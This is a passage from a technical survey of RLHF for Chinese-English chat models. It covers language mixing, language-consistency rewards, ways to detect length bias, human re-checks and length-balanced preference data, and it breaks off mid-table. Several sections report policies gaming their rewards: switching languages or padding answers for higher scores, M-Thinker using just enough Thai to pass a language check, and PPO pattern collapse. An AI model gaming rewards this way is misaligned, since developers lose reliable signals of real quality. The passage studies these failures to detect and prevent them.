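In a hypothetical example, a reward model scores English answers 0.1 points higher than equally good Chinese ones, and the SFT model answers one Chinese question in 10,000 in English. With β at 0.01, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty would answer about 69% of Chinese questions in English, by the same calculation used earlier for closing offers of help. Preference pairs in which the wrong-language answer loses would remove this incentive, but such pairs are scarce if chat models seldom make the mistake.

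Finally, a scorer may ignore language. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) describes a reward for matching the meaning of a reference answer. The similarity measure works across languages, so an answer partly in another language could still score well. The researchers therefore added a check that gives 1 if the answer's writing system is consistent and 0 if it is mixed. A scorer that ignores language doesn't directly reward switching, but the policy can switch without penalty whenever another language makes it easier to earn points for something else.

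*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately produced this kind of drift. The researchers fine-tuned a model to answer one set of questions and refuse another when it reasoned in English, and to do the reverse when it reasoned in Chinese. At first it reasoned in Chinese about 40% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the second set then moved it towards Chinese on both sets, although language was not part of the reward. The link between language and behaviour was artificial, but a policy that writes better answers in one language could drift in the same way.

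### Tests that put the same content in different languages

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested four reward models on professionally translated prompts and answers in 23 languages. English received the lowest scores on average, while Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew were among the highest. In one case, a Skywork model scored a poor answer to a loaded question at −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. It still ranked the better answer first in both languages, so a test of pairwise accuracy would miss the difference. Zhou and colleagues warn that a policy could learn to get higher scores by switching languages, but they did not train one to test this.

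They translated the prompt along with the answer, so their scores also don't show that switching languages would earn a higher reward. A Hindi answer might score high after a Hindi prompt and low after an English one. The highest scores mostly went to languages with little text on the web, so the gap between Chinese and English is probably smaller than the Ukrainian example suggests.

The gap may also vary between reward models. Zhou and colleagues found that scorers largely agreed on which languages ranked highest and lowest, but not on the exact pattern of differences. *M-RewardBench* (2024), the benchmark that supplied their translations, tests whether a reward model picks the same winner in each language rather than measuring this gap.

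Two studies of LLM judges compare answers in different languages directly, which is closer to the test needed. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, showed four judges good English answers beside their Chinese translations. The judges called 82% to 98% of these comparisons ties. When they chose, all four picked Chinese more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest imbalance, picking Chinese in 15.0% of comparisons and English in 2.6%. If it supplied the reward, a policy would win slightly more comparisons by writing in Chinese.

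Yin also translated whole comparisons from English into Chinese or a mixture of the two. This changed 10.7% to 14.4% of the verdicts, and every judge was most accurate in English. Some of the changes may come from the translations, which a language model produced.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), by contrast, found that judges mostly favoured English answers when the question was in English. Some almost always preferred English answers even when the question was in another language, which would reward answers in the wrong language.

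Switching languages is a plausible way for a policy to exploit a Chinese-English chat reward model, but none of these studies demonstrates it. A direct test would keep a Chinese prompt fixed and score equally good answers in Chinese, English and a mixture of the two. If anything, the evidence from finished chat models suggests that post-training reduces mixing. Li and colleagues found mixing in 14.8% of Qwen2.5-32B's responses to Chinese mathematics problems before supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and in 8.8% afterwards. They cannot say which stage caused the drop.

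### Mixing under a reward for correct answers

Li and colleagues observed a large rise in language mixing under a reward that checked the final answer and did not come from a chat reward model. They tested a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, at several points in GRPO training on mathematics. At each point, the model answered English problems that were not in its training data.

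| Training step | Share of responses that mixed languages | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 66% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 58% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 86% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |

Up to step 800, mixed responses scored higher than single-language ones in the same groups, so GRPO would have made mixing more common. At step 1,200, mixed responses scored slightly lower, but mixing later reached 100%, so higher scores cannot explain the whole rise.

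The samples also seem small. Every share in the original figures is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests about 64 responses at each step and only nine in a single language at step 1,200. The result may not apply to larger models. In a separate test by Li and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 never mixed languages on English problems.

Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model trained with correctness rewards, mixed languages in 77.4% of its responses to Chinese problems and 0.6% of its responses to English ones. But only 4.3% of the tokens in its responses to Chinese problems were in the other language, and some switches were trivial, such as the heading "Final Answer" in a Chinese response. Li and colleagues call their claim about correctness rewards preliminary because these models usually go through other training stages.

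### Harder problems

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, studied how mixing changes with difficulty. They used logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth, and made the puzzles harder by increasing the number of people from two to eight. A program identified the language of each line of reasoning, and the researchers measured mixing by entropy:

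H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the reasoning in language i. H is zero if all the reasoning is in one language and rises as the languages become more evenly balanced.

Mixing mostly increased with the number of people in the puzzle, and it also increased with the level of mathematics. For a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, average entropy across the tested languages was 0.09 for elementary questions, 0.31 for high school and 0.35 for college. Science and mathematics produced more mixing than the humanities, even though, judging by the models' accuracy, they were not clearly harder. Length may explain part of the effect of difficulty, because harder problems lead to longer reasoning, and Li and colleagues found slightly more switches per token in longer responses.

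Reasoning stayed mostly in the user's language when the prompt was in Chinese or English. Final answers were mostly in the user's language in every language tested, so a user who sees only the answer would seldom notice that the reasoning had switched languages. Checking one line at a time can miss a single English word in a Chinese sentence, so the study provides little evidence about the mildest kind of mixing.

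### Telling annotators to mark mixing down

Zhipu's annotation guidelines for ChatGLM, described by Hou and colleagues, count unexpected language mixing against an answer. The word "unexpected" allows for borrowed terms. Annotators still judged overall quality, so a mixed answer could win if it was more accurate.

The reward model can learn this rule only from pairs in which one answer mixes languages more than the other. If 1% of answers contained mixing, about 2% of pairs would have it in only one answer. That would be roughly 4,400 of Zhipu's 220,000 comparisons, and in some of those the mixed answer would win for other reasons. Hou and colleagues don't report how often answers mixed languages before and after training, so the effect of the instruction is unknown.

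### Rewards for staying in one language

DeepSeek added an explicit reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, a model trained only on rewards for correctness and format, sometimes combined English and Chinese in its reasoning. For R1, the developers added a language-consistency reward:

reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

A passage with 95 Chinese words and 5 English ones earns 0.95. DeepSeek added this score directly to the other rewards, so it can determine which of several equally correct responses training reinforces. The formula has no exception for borrowed terms, so a policy could raise its score by replacing a familiar English name with an obscure Chinese one. The helpfulness reward model could not discourage language mixing in the reasoning, because it scored only the final summary.

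DeepSeek tested the effect of the language-consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. The language consistency of the model's reasoning fell steadily during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. With the reward, mathematics results were about the same and coding results were slightly worse. The developers accepted the drop in coding results because people find the more consistent output easier to read.

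The reward did not eliminate language mixing, which Wang and colleagues still found in R1. Li and colleagues found it in 27.1% of R1's responses to Chinese problems and 10.9% of R1-Zero's, although DeepSeek's account suggests that R1 should mix languages less. They think the discrepancy may arise because they always took the model's most probable next token, whereas DeepSeek sampled with more randomness.

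The French developer Mistral reported no loss of reasoning performance from a similar measure. In *Magistral* (2025), early training runs often produced a mixture of English, Chinese and Russian. Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages. It removed formulas and code from each problem, its reasoning and its answer, and had a classifier identify the language of each part. A response earned an extra 0.1 points if all three parts were in the same language. Removing code before the check avoids penalising a Chinese answer for the English keywords in its code.

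A policy can also game a language check. *Think Natively* (2025) introduced M-Thinker, which combines a strict yes-or-no language check with a reward for reasoning that agrees with the model's English reasoning. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) found that M-Thinker often filled its supposedly Thai reasoning with Chinese and English words, using just enough Thai to pass. DeepSeek's formula should be harder to exploit this way, since every foreign word lowers the score a little. Language detectors also make mistakes. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside an English frame, a standard tool labelled 44% of these prompts as English.

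### Training on prompts that trigger the fault

In 2025, Zhipu ended GLM-4.5's general reinforcement learning with a stage called Pathology RL, which targeted language mixing, excessive repetition and formatting mistakes. These faults often appeared in less than 1% of outputs, so penalising them during ordinary training was inefficient. Zhipu instead collected prompts that were very likely to trigger them and penalised the faults on those prompts.

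GRPO learns from differences between answers in a group, so a group without a mixed-language answer provides no information about mixing. If 1% of answers are mixed, only about 15% of groups of 16 contain one. Choosing prompts that raise the rate to 30% increases that share to more than 99%.

Zhipu says this stage lowered the remaining error rates but gives no figures. Training on such prompts could teach a model to avoid English where it is needed, so a well-designed prompt set would include requests that require English terms.

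For GLM-5 in 2026, Zhipu listed "language disfluencies" among the basic errors that general reinforcement learning should reduce, alongside factual mistakes and failures to follow instructions. In the last step of post-training, the model learned from its own earlier versions to recover skills it had lost during training. Zhipu again gives no separate result for language mixing.

### Whether to leave mixed reasoning alone

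The main argument for letting models switch languages while reasoning is that preventing it can lower accuracy. Li and colleagues blocked English tokens while QwQ-32B-Preview worked on Chinese versions of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) also found that rewarding language consistency lowered accuracy. Without that reward, models trained on Chinese or German problems never kept their reasoning entirely in the training language. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), a model given Chinese problems reasoned in English until the researchers withheld the reward when it did so. The models trained to reason in Chinese did consistently worse than those trained to reason in English.

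The last two results are weak evidence that mixing itself helps. They compare reasoning in a weaker language with reasoning that can use a stronger one, so the loss may come from giving up English. The 5.6-point drop has a similar weakness, because MATH500 was originally in English. On fill-in problems from China's college entrance examination, QwQ-32B-Preview did better when restricted to Chinese. Wang and colleagues found that restricting reasoning to Chinese characters made little difference to accuracy on Chinese logic puzzles. Li and colleagues acknowledge that blocking tokens is crude and may itself lower accuracy.

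Li and colleagues also tested individual language switches by blocking or forcing them. In one set of 2,144 switches from MATH500, 79% did not change whether the final answer was correct, 11% helped and 10% did harm. They then trained a small classifier to predict which switches would help and used it to guide the model. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 points on the examination problems, though the gains varied considerably between test splits.

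The argument against mixed-language reasoning is that some readers can't follow it. Some products show the reasoning to users, and developers read it to find errors. A person who knows only Chinese cannot check an argument whose crucial step is in English. This matters most on hard problems, where both mixing and mistakes are more common.

A developer can penalise language mixing in the answer without restricting the reasoning, since the two are separate. This is the safer default when nobody reads the reasoning. When people do read it, the results from DeepSeek's test, which found a small loss, and Mistral's, which found none, suggest that keeping the reasoning in one language usually does little harm to performance. A developer should still measure accuracy separately on Chinese and English problems before enforcing this.

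## Detecting length bias: correlations, controlled pairs and human re-checks

The quickest check for length bias is the reward-length correlation, which needs only the scores and lengths of a set of answers. It cannot separate bias from a justified preference for fuller answers. Controlled pairs separate the two better, because the answers in each pair differ in length and in as little else as possible. Neither test shows whether a policy with a higher reward writes better answers, so developers also need a human re-check, in which people compare answers afresh.

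### Correlation over all answers and within each prompt

For answers with lengths ℓᵢ and scores rᵢ, the Pearson correlation is

ρ = Σ(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √( Σ(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)² · Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² )

where ℓ̄ and r̄ are the averages. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line. One runaway answer that hits the maximum length can dominate it. Spearman's rank correlation is less sensitive to such outliers, because it applies the same formula to each answer's rank by length and rank by score. If there are no ties, it simplifies to 1 − 6Σdᵢ²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of answers and dᵢ is the gap between an answer's two ranks.

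Both statistics can be misleading when calculated across answers to different prompts. In this invented example, a reward model scores three answers to each of three prompts.

| Prompt | Lengths (tokens) | Scores | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is 2028 a leap year? | 20, 40, 60 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | −1 |
| How long should I boil an egg? | 100, 150, 200 | 1.0, 1.2, 1.0 | 0 |
| Plan three days in Beijing | 400, 500, 600 | 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 | −1 |
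| All nine answers | | | 0.92 |

The rank correlation between length and score over all nine answers is 0.84, but scores do not rise with length within any single prompt. The positive correlation comes entirely from differences between prompts. Travel plans are long and score high, while answers about leap years are short and score low.

Differences of this kind do not affect the ideal policy. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x)·e^(r(x, y)/β). Adding five points to every travel plan multiplies all their weights by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalised. Lamparth and colleagues point out that such a shift can still change how strongly a reward seems to depend on a feature like length. For policy training and best-of-N selection, the useful measure is therefore the correlation between length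 and reward among answers to the same prompt.

Pooled and within-prompt correlations between length and score also differ widely in real data. Fein and colleagues used five reward models to score 64 answers to each of 512 English prompts. The average absolute correlation was 0.32 when pooled but only 0.10 within prompts. The pooled correlation can also understate length bias, because a correction for length can bring it close to zero while scores still depend on length within prompts.

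Measuring the correlation between answer length and reward score within each prompt requires several answers per prompt. With only two, the Pearson correlation is always 1 or −1 unless the lengths or scores are equal. For ordinary preference pairs, reporting how often the longer answer gets the higher score is simpler.

### Chinese and English answers in one sample

Pooling two languages causes the same problem, and the choice of unit of length can reverse the result. Suppose a reward model scores three English answers and three Chinese answers with roughly the same content. The token counts below use the GPT-4 tokenizer rates given earlier.

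| Answer | Characters | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, short | 900 | 194 | 1.5 |
| English, medium | 1,200 | 259 | 1.6 |
| English, long | 1,500 | 324 | 1.5 |
| Chinese, short | 300 | 345 | 1.1 |
| Chinese, medium | 400 | 460 | 1.2 |
| Chinese, long | 500 | 575 | 1.1 |

Within each language, the correlation between answer length and reward is zero, whether length is measured in characters or tokens. Across all six answers, it is 0.89 in characters and −0.78 in tokens, because the reward model scores the English answers 0.4 points higher and they are longer in characters but shorter in tokens. Pooling the languages could therefore mislead an analyst into concluding that the model rewards length if they count characters, or penalises it if they count tokens.

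Within-prompt correlations avoid this problem because answers to one prompt are normally in the same language. But their average can still hide a strong correlation in the less common language, so each language needs a separate figure. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 on Chinese prompts and zero on English ones, and a tenth of the prompts are Chinese, the average is only 0.05.

### Why a correlation alone cannot show bias

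Even a within-prompt correlation may come from quality, because the fuller of two answers is often the better one. A correlation of zero does not rule out bias either. Suppose a policy tends to ramble, so that every extra 100 tokens lower an answer's quality by 0.2 points, and the reward model adds 0.2 points per 100 tokens for length alone. The bias then cancels the whole loss of quality, and scores stay flat across lengths.

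The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effect. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the correlation unchanged, but it affects policy training the same way as dividing β by ten, so any length bias would change the policy's response lengths much more. Testers should also report the slope, in points per 100 tokens or characters.

The same correlation for human ratings of the same answers is a useful baseline. If the within-prompt correlation with length is 0.1 for people's ratings and 0.4 for the reward model's scores, the reward model exaggerates people's preference for longer answers. Only a test that changes length directly can show how much of the human correlation is itself a bias.

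### Controlled pairs

To make a controlled pair, a tester lengthens or shortens an answer without changing its content, then scores both versions. The tester can lengthen an answer by restating a point or adding a summary, and shorten it by deleting such sentences. Someone should then check that both versions make the same claims.

Rewriting also changes the style, which affects reward model scores too. Fein and colleagues estimated how closely a text matched a language model's style by measuring how predictable the text was to that model compared with several others. All five reward models gave higher scores to text in the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. A rewritten answer could therefore score higher because it sounds like Qwen. As a control, the tester can have the same model reword the answer at its original length and see whether the score changes.

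Fein and colleagues' own length test used GSM8K, a set of English school mathematics problems. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters tried each problem 100 times, and the researchers took one correct and one incorrect solution of about equal length. The same model then padded the correct solution, as described earlier. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. It also gives two correlations with length, a pooled rank correlation on RewardBench 2 (a newer version of RewardBench) and the average Pearson correlation within GSM8K questions.

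| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins | Pooled correlation, RewardBench 2 | Within-question correlation, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | −0.02 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | 0.03 |

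When the correct solution was concise, the DeBERTa model did no better than guessing. Its accuracy rose to 83.7% when the correct solution was verbose, so that score mostly reflects a preference for length rather than skill at mathematics. The three Skywork models did worse by 8 to 14 percentage points when the correct solution was verbose, and the AllenAI model did worse by 25. Fein and colleagues think these models did worse because their developers overcorrected when they curated the training data. Nadaf also found that an earlier Skywork model penalised length, but tested only three pairs.

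In the controlled pairs, four of the five models favour short answers, although the pooled correlations alone would suggest that all five favour long ones. Both results can be true, because longer answers in RewardBench 2 may also be better. The within-question correlations are close to zero for the four newer models, so ordinary differences in length between solutions hardly affected their scores. The penalty for long answers may appear only when a solution is nearly three times its usual length, or the rewritten style may cause it.

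The pairs also don't hold content strictly fixed. The researchers instructed a small model to add explanation and context, and it could also have added mistakes, which would justify a lower score. They also lengthened only the correct solutions. Lengthening the incorrect ones too would show whether the DeBERTa model scores long incorrect solutions above short correct ones, as its other results suggest.

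The test covers only English mathematics, so it doesn't measure length bias in Chinese or in open-ended chat. A Chinese version would need solutions padded in Chinese, not translations of the padded English, because padding takes different forms in the two languages. Open-ended chat has no answer key, so people would have to judge whether the added text was useful.

### Warning signs during training

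Tests on a fixed set of answers can also miss problems, because training leads the policy to write answers unlike those in the set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set cannot show whether a correction removed a bias, shifted it to another feature or went too far, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set. None of the 30 published works they reviewed on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to show that the bias was gone. They recommend also testing answers that at least two different policies produce after training or best-of-N selection, and checking whether features other than length have changed.

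In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) at Fudan University and ByteDance documented an early case of a policy drifting in this way. They trained separate 7-billion-parameter reward models for English and Chinese. The English model was trained on 160,000 pairs from a public dataset, and the Chinese model on 30,000 of the 39,000 pairs that professional annotators had labelled.

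The Chinese reward model was more accurate on its own test set, but the researchers attribute this to easier pairs, most of which contained one clearly better answer. In the pairs where the Chinese model disagreed most with people, it gave the higher score to a notably longer answer with varying amounts of invented information. In one example, a user asks who Zou Kai is. The answer people preferred correctly describes a gymnast born in Sichuan in 1988. The longer one gives the wrong birth date and birthplace and says he competed at the 2000 Sydney Olympics, when he was 12. The English model's worst errors were low scores for answers that admitted a lack of information. The researchers read only several examples, which suggest length bias in the Chinese model but are too few to measure it.

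During training, the policy then settled into fixed patterns that earned abnormally high scores, which Zheng and colleagues call pattern collapse. They studied it mainly on Chinese data, using a standard version of PPO. The training loss converged smoothly and the reward rose, but neither human nor GPT-4 evaluations showed a matching improvement in the answers. The score distribution, which had kept its shape during stable training, developed a long tail.

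Zheng and colleagues found that other measurements gave better warning than the reward or the loss. They tracked average answer length, KL divergence from the SFT model and perplexity, which measures how uncertain the policy is about its own text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) )

Here n is the number of tokens and π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) is the probability the policy gave to token t after the prompt and the preceding tokens. If it gave every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. The collapsed policy wrote uniformly longer answers with lower perplexity, as one would expect from a model repeating a familiar pattern. A monitor that raised an alarm only when perplexity rose would have missed this failure.

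None of these measurements is conclusive alone. KL divergence grows whenever a policy learns something, and answers may become longer because they are more complete. Rising reward, length and KL divergence are a concern when an independent measure of quality, either from people or from a scorer trained on different data, stays flat or falls. MiniMax also monitored length while training its M1 model.

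In a bilingual run, each of these curves needs a Chinese and an English version. Suppose a fifth of the training prompts are Chinese, and the average Chinese answer grows from 300 tokens to 450 while the English average stays at 300. The overall average rises only 10%, from 300 to 330, which is easy to dismiss even though Chinese answers have become 50% longer.

Accuracy on preference pairs is not the independent check. Zheng and colleagues found that their reward models were about as accurate after 200 training steps as after a full pass through the data, yet PPO worked poorly when started from the 200-step version.

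### Designing a human re-check

In a human re-check, annotators compare answers from the policy before and after training, on prompts that neither the policy nor the reward model has seen. Annotators should not know which model wrote which answer. The order of the answers should vary, ideally with different annotators seeing each pair in opposite orders. Wen and colleagues found no significant position preference among their human annotators, but GPT-4o tended to prefer whichever answer came later. Swapping the order therefore matters most when a language model does part of the judging, though it takes little effort with human annotators too.

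Annotators also need the option of a tie. If they have to choose between two equally good answers, even a slight taste for length can decide the result. Chinese teams often use a good/same/bad count, or GSB. In Wen and colleagues' version, an annotator enters "g" if answer A is better than answer B, "s" if they are equally good and "b" if A is worse. With G, S and B for the three totals, a simple summary is

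net preference = (G − B) / (G + S + B)

Teams should publish the numbers of wins, ties and losses, because leaving out ties can make a result look much stronger. Quark's comparison of Writing-R1 with the SFT model, described earlier, had 47 wins, 106 ties and 13 losses. The net preference is 20%, but the win rate without ties is 78%.

When annotators compare a new Chinese policy with the old one on, say, 200 prompts, length needs its own analysis. The simplest method is to look separately at the pairs whose two responses are similar in length.

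| Hypothetical pairs | Good | Same | Bad | Net preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths within 10% | 24 | 32 | 24 | 0% |
| New answer longer by more than 10% | 66 | 18 | 36 | 25% |
| All pairs | 90 | 50 | 60 | 15% |

The whole advantage comes from the pairs in which the new answer is longer. This may be because those answers contain more useful content, or because annotators prefer longer answers. To find out, an editor could cut the padding from the longer answers and have other annotators repeat the comparison. If the shortened answers do just as well, the advantage comes from something other than the padding.

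Restricting the count to pairs of similar length discards data, and the remaining prompts may be untypical. A statistical adjustment keeps every pair that is not a tie. One version fits

P(new answer preferred) = σ(a + c·Δ)

where Δ is the difference in length, c is the estimated effect of length and σ(a) is the predicted preference when both answers are equally long. If σ(a) is close to 50%, there is no sign of improvement apart from length. But the adjustment also removes credit for useful detail, just as a length correction in a reward model can. Fein and colleagues add that an adjustment fitted across all prompts may not hold for particular ones, since the effect of length varies between them.

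The comparison should use native readers and report Chinese and English separately. Zheng and colleagues did so for the policies they trained with a more stable version of PPO. On English prompts testing helpfulness, annotators preferred the trained policy 44% of the time and the SFT model 30%. On those testing harmlessness, the figures were 62% and 5%. The trained Chinese policy also beat its SFT model in both categories. The English improvement was much larger for harmlessness, which a single combined figure would not have shown.

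### CheemsBench, a human-labelled Chinese test

Human comparisons like those used to re-check a policy can also test a reward model. Wen and colleagues built CheemsBench for this purpose, with 1,146 Chinese prompts from open datasets and 1,346 instructions from real users. Each prompt has five answers from a mix of models, including Qwen2, GLM-4 and GPT-4. Twenty-nine graduates, who could look up facts, compared the answers in overlapping groups of three.

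Such judgments can form loops, as when annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no ranking fits them all. The researchers' algorithm finds these loops and treats the answers in them as equally good, then ranks the rest. This leaves 17,600 comparisons, not counting ties. About 20% of the original human judgments conflicted with the final rankings, compared with 26% to 32% when GPT-4o did the labelling.

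The table shows how often several reward models agreed with the human preference. The third column counts only the prompts on which a model ordered every pair correctly.

| Reward model | Open prompts | User instructions | User instructions, every pair correct | RewardBench (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheemsRM | 85.7% | 83.2% | 43.1% | 91.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.4% | 74.8% | 31.1% | 93.8% |
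| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 71.4% | 65.2% | 20.0% | 90.2% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 70.8% | 64.7% | 18.6% | 83.2% |

The researchers trained their own model, CheemsRM, partly on preferences collected by the same procedure, so some of its lead may come from matching these annotators' tastes. CheemsBench does seem to predict practical usefulness. When the researchers had 26 reward models pick the best of 32 answers, CheemsBench results tracked the quality of the chosen answers more closely than RewardBench's did, in both Chinese and English.

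CheemsBench contains no controlled pairs, so its accuracy figures do not measure length bias. But a reward model that simply preferred longer answers would not do well on it, because preferred answers are slightly shorter on average than rejected ones. They average 437 characters in both halves of the benchmark, while rejected answers average 454 in one half and 446 in the other. Each prompt has five ranked answers, so a developer could also measure how length correlates with human rank within each prompt and compare that with how it correlates with a reward model's scores.

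### When the re-check shares the bias

Wen and colleagues report that CheemsBench annotators tended to choose the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. The averages can hide this pattern, because a few very long rejected answers may be enough to raise the average length of rejected answers. The preferences were not very strong, but they appeared even though the guidelines told annotators to avoid "excessive or redundant information" and allowed time to check facts.

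Any human re-check can repeat the bias it is meant to detect. If a policy writes longer answers because annotators preferred them in the training pairs, the same annotators, or others with similar habits and guidelines, will probably prefer that policy. Their new judgments are therefore not independent evidence that the answers improved. Blinding and order-swapping don't help, because the annotators are reacting to the text itself.

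Experts who check claims are less likely to share the preference for longer answers, as Wu and Aji found in an experiment with planted errors. Annotators can also mark sentences that a user wouldn't need, which exposes padding even in an answer they prefer. A more direct method is to mix controlled pairs into the human comparison without telling the annotators. Suppose they choose the padded copy of an answer in 58% of non-tied cases. A new policy whose answers contain a similar amount of extra text would then need to win clearly more than 58% of its comparisons to provide evidence of better answers.

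## Balancing preference data by length

One remedy for length bias is to choose the reward model's preference pairs so that the longer answer is preferred in about half of them. The model then cannot lower its loss merely by preferring longer answers. Hou and colleagues used a version of this method, called bucket-based length balancing, for ChatGLM.

### The procedure

Their method has three steps:

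1. For each pair, count the tokens in both answers and take the absolute difference, d = |ℓ(y_w) − ℓ(y_l)|.
2. Put pairs with similar values of d into the same bucket, for example 0 to 49 tokens, 50 to 99 and so on.
3. Within each bucket, equalize the number of pairs in which the longer answer won and the number in which the shorter one won.

Hou and colleagues do not specify how to equalize the two groups. The simplest way is to discard pairs at random from the larger one. If a bucket holds 1,000 pairs and the longer answer won 600 of them, dropping 200 of those 600 leaves 400 wins each for the longer and shorter answers and removes 20% of the data.

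Before balancing, a scorer that used only length would match the annotators 60% of the time, and its loss would be lowest if it scored the longer answer log(600/400), or about 0.41, points higher. After balancing, it would match them 50% of the time, and its loss would be lowest with no bonus for length.

Balancing ensures only that as many pairs favour the shorter answer as the longer one, and it does not change the labels. If an annotator chose a padded answer over a better short one, that misleading pair stays in the data unless the random deletion removes it.

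### What wide buckets leave behind

Hou and colleagues note that narrower buckets reduce length bias more effectively, but they don't give the width they used. The next example splits the same 1,000 pairs by length difference to show why width matters. Each cell gives wins for the longer answer, then for the shorter one.

| Length difference | Original pairs | Balanced as one wide bucket | Balanced as two buckets |
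|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 49 tokens | 210 and 250 | 140 and 250 | 210 and 210 |
| 50 to 199 tokens | 390 and 150 | 260 and 150 | 150 and 150 |
| All pairs | 600 and 400 | 400 and 400 | 360 and 360 |

The wide bucket looks balanced in total, but the longer answer still wins 63% of the pairs with a large difference. If the differences average 25 tokens in the first row and 125 in the second, winning answers remain about 14 tokens longer than losing ones. That is enough to teach a length bias. For a reward model that starts out giving both answers equal scores, the slope of the loss with respect to the length bias b is

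−½ · average of (ℓ(y_w) − ℓ(y_l))

so training raises b whenever winners are longer on average. In a balanced bucket, this average cannot exceed half the bucket's width. The limit is 5 tokens for a bucket 10 tokens wide and 100 tokens for one 200 wide.

Balancing within narrower buckets discards more data. The two buckets in the example keep 720 pairs, compared with 800 for the single one. Very small buckets also lose a larger share of their pairs to chance. If the longer answer has a 50% chance of winning, the two groups in a bucket of n pairs will differ in size by about 0.8√n pairs on average. A bucket of 400 pairs would therefore lose about 16 of them, or 4%, while a bucket of 16 would lose about three, or 20%.

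### Discarding, reweighting and collecting pairs

A developer can keep all 1,000 pairs by giving each of the 600 longer wins a weight of 2/3 in the loss, so that their total weight is 400, the same as that of the shorter wins. By a standard formula for effective sample size, the weighted data are equivalent to about 960 equally weighted pairs, compared with 800 after discarding. Reweighting is the better choice when human labels are scarce, but it works poorly in very lopsided buckets. If the longer answer won 95 pairs out of 100, the other five would carry half the total weight, and a single mislabelled pair among them would carry a tenth of it.

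Both methods treat all pairs in a bucket alike if the longer answer won. *DynaCF* (2026) reweights pairs more selectively. When the winning answer is much longer than the losing one, it shortens redundant text in the winner and uses the edited version to estimate how much the reward model depends on length. Pairs that show this dependence get less weight. The edited answer must share at least 55% of its tokens with the original, or 75% for code, and edits to mathematics and code must preserve every number. If no edit passes these checks, the pair keeps its full weight.

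The third option is to add 200 pairs in which the shorter answer wins. The developer would have to look for pairs in which the shorter answer is likely to win, such as a concise answer from a strong model and a rambling one from a weak model. If pairs were collected at random, annotators would presumably keep choosing the longer answer 60% of the time and the gap would grow. But with selected pairs, the reward model could learn to recognise the strong model's style instead of judging the answers.

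### ChatGLM's answers after balancing

Hou and colleagues trained on 221,866 comparisons but don't say whether they counted these before or after balancing. Their 32-billion-parameter reward model had an accuracy of 68% on its training data and, as noted earlier, 65% on the test set. They compare the 65% with about 64% for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 reward model, although Meta used a different test set. These accuracies don't show whether balancing helped, because Hou and colleagues give no accuracy for a ChatGLM reward model trained without it.

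They also measured the average answer length of the chat models. The percentages below come directly from those averages.

| Average answer length in tokens | ChatGLM-6B | ChatGLM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 255.3 | 305.6 |
| After DPO | 427.5 (+67.4%) | 410.9 (+34.5%) |
| After PPO | 237.4 (−7.0%) | 379.6 (+24.2%) |

The paper reports increases of 32.6% and 22.9% for the 32B model, but these do not match its token counts. It also states that every trained model wrote longer answers than the SFT model, but the 6B model's answers became shorter after PPO.

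The 32B model's answers grew longer despite the balancing. Some length bias may have survived within wide buckets, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they could not entirely remove the reward model's biases. The reward model may also have favoured lists and headings, which balancing by length does not address, or the longer answers may have been more complete. The training algorithm evidently matters too, since DPO and PPO changed the length of the 6B model's answers in opposite directions. Singhal and colleagues, who did not balance their data, likewise found that DPO lengthened answers on all three datasets.

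These results don't show how much the balancing contributed. Hou and colleagues ran a separate comparison with and without their reference rewards, but not with and without balancing. Answers grew by 24% with balancing, and they might have grown by the same amount or much more without it.

### Controlled tests in English

Singhal and colleagues did make that comparison, using nearly the same method with buckets 10 tokens wide. They trained reward models on the original and the balanced pairs, then trained policies with PPO.

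| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy, original pairs | 61.5% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
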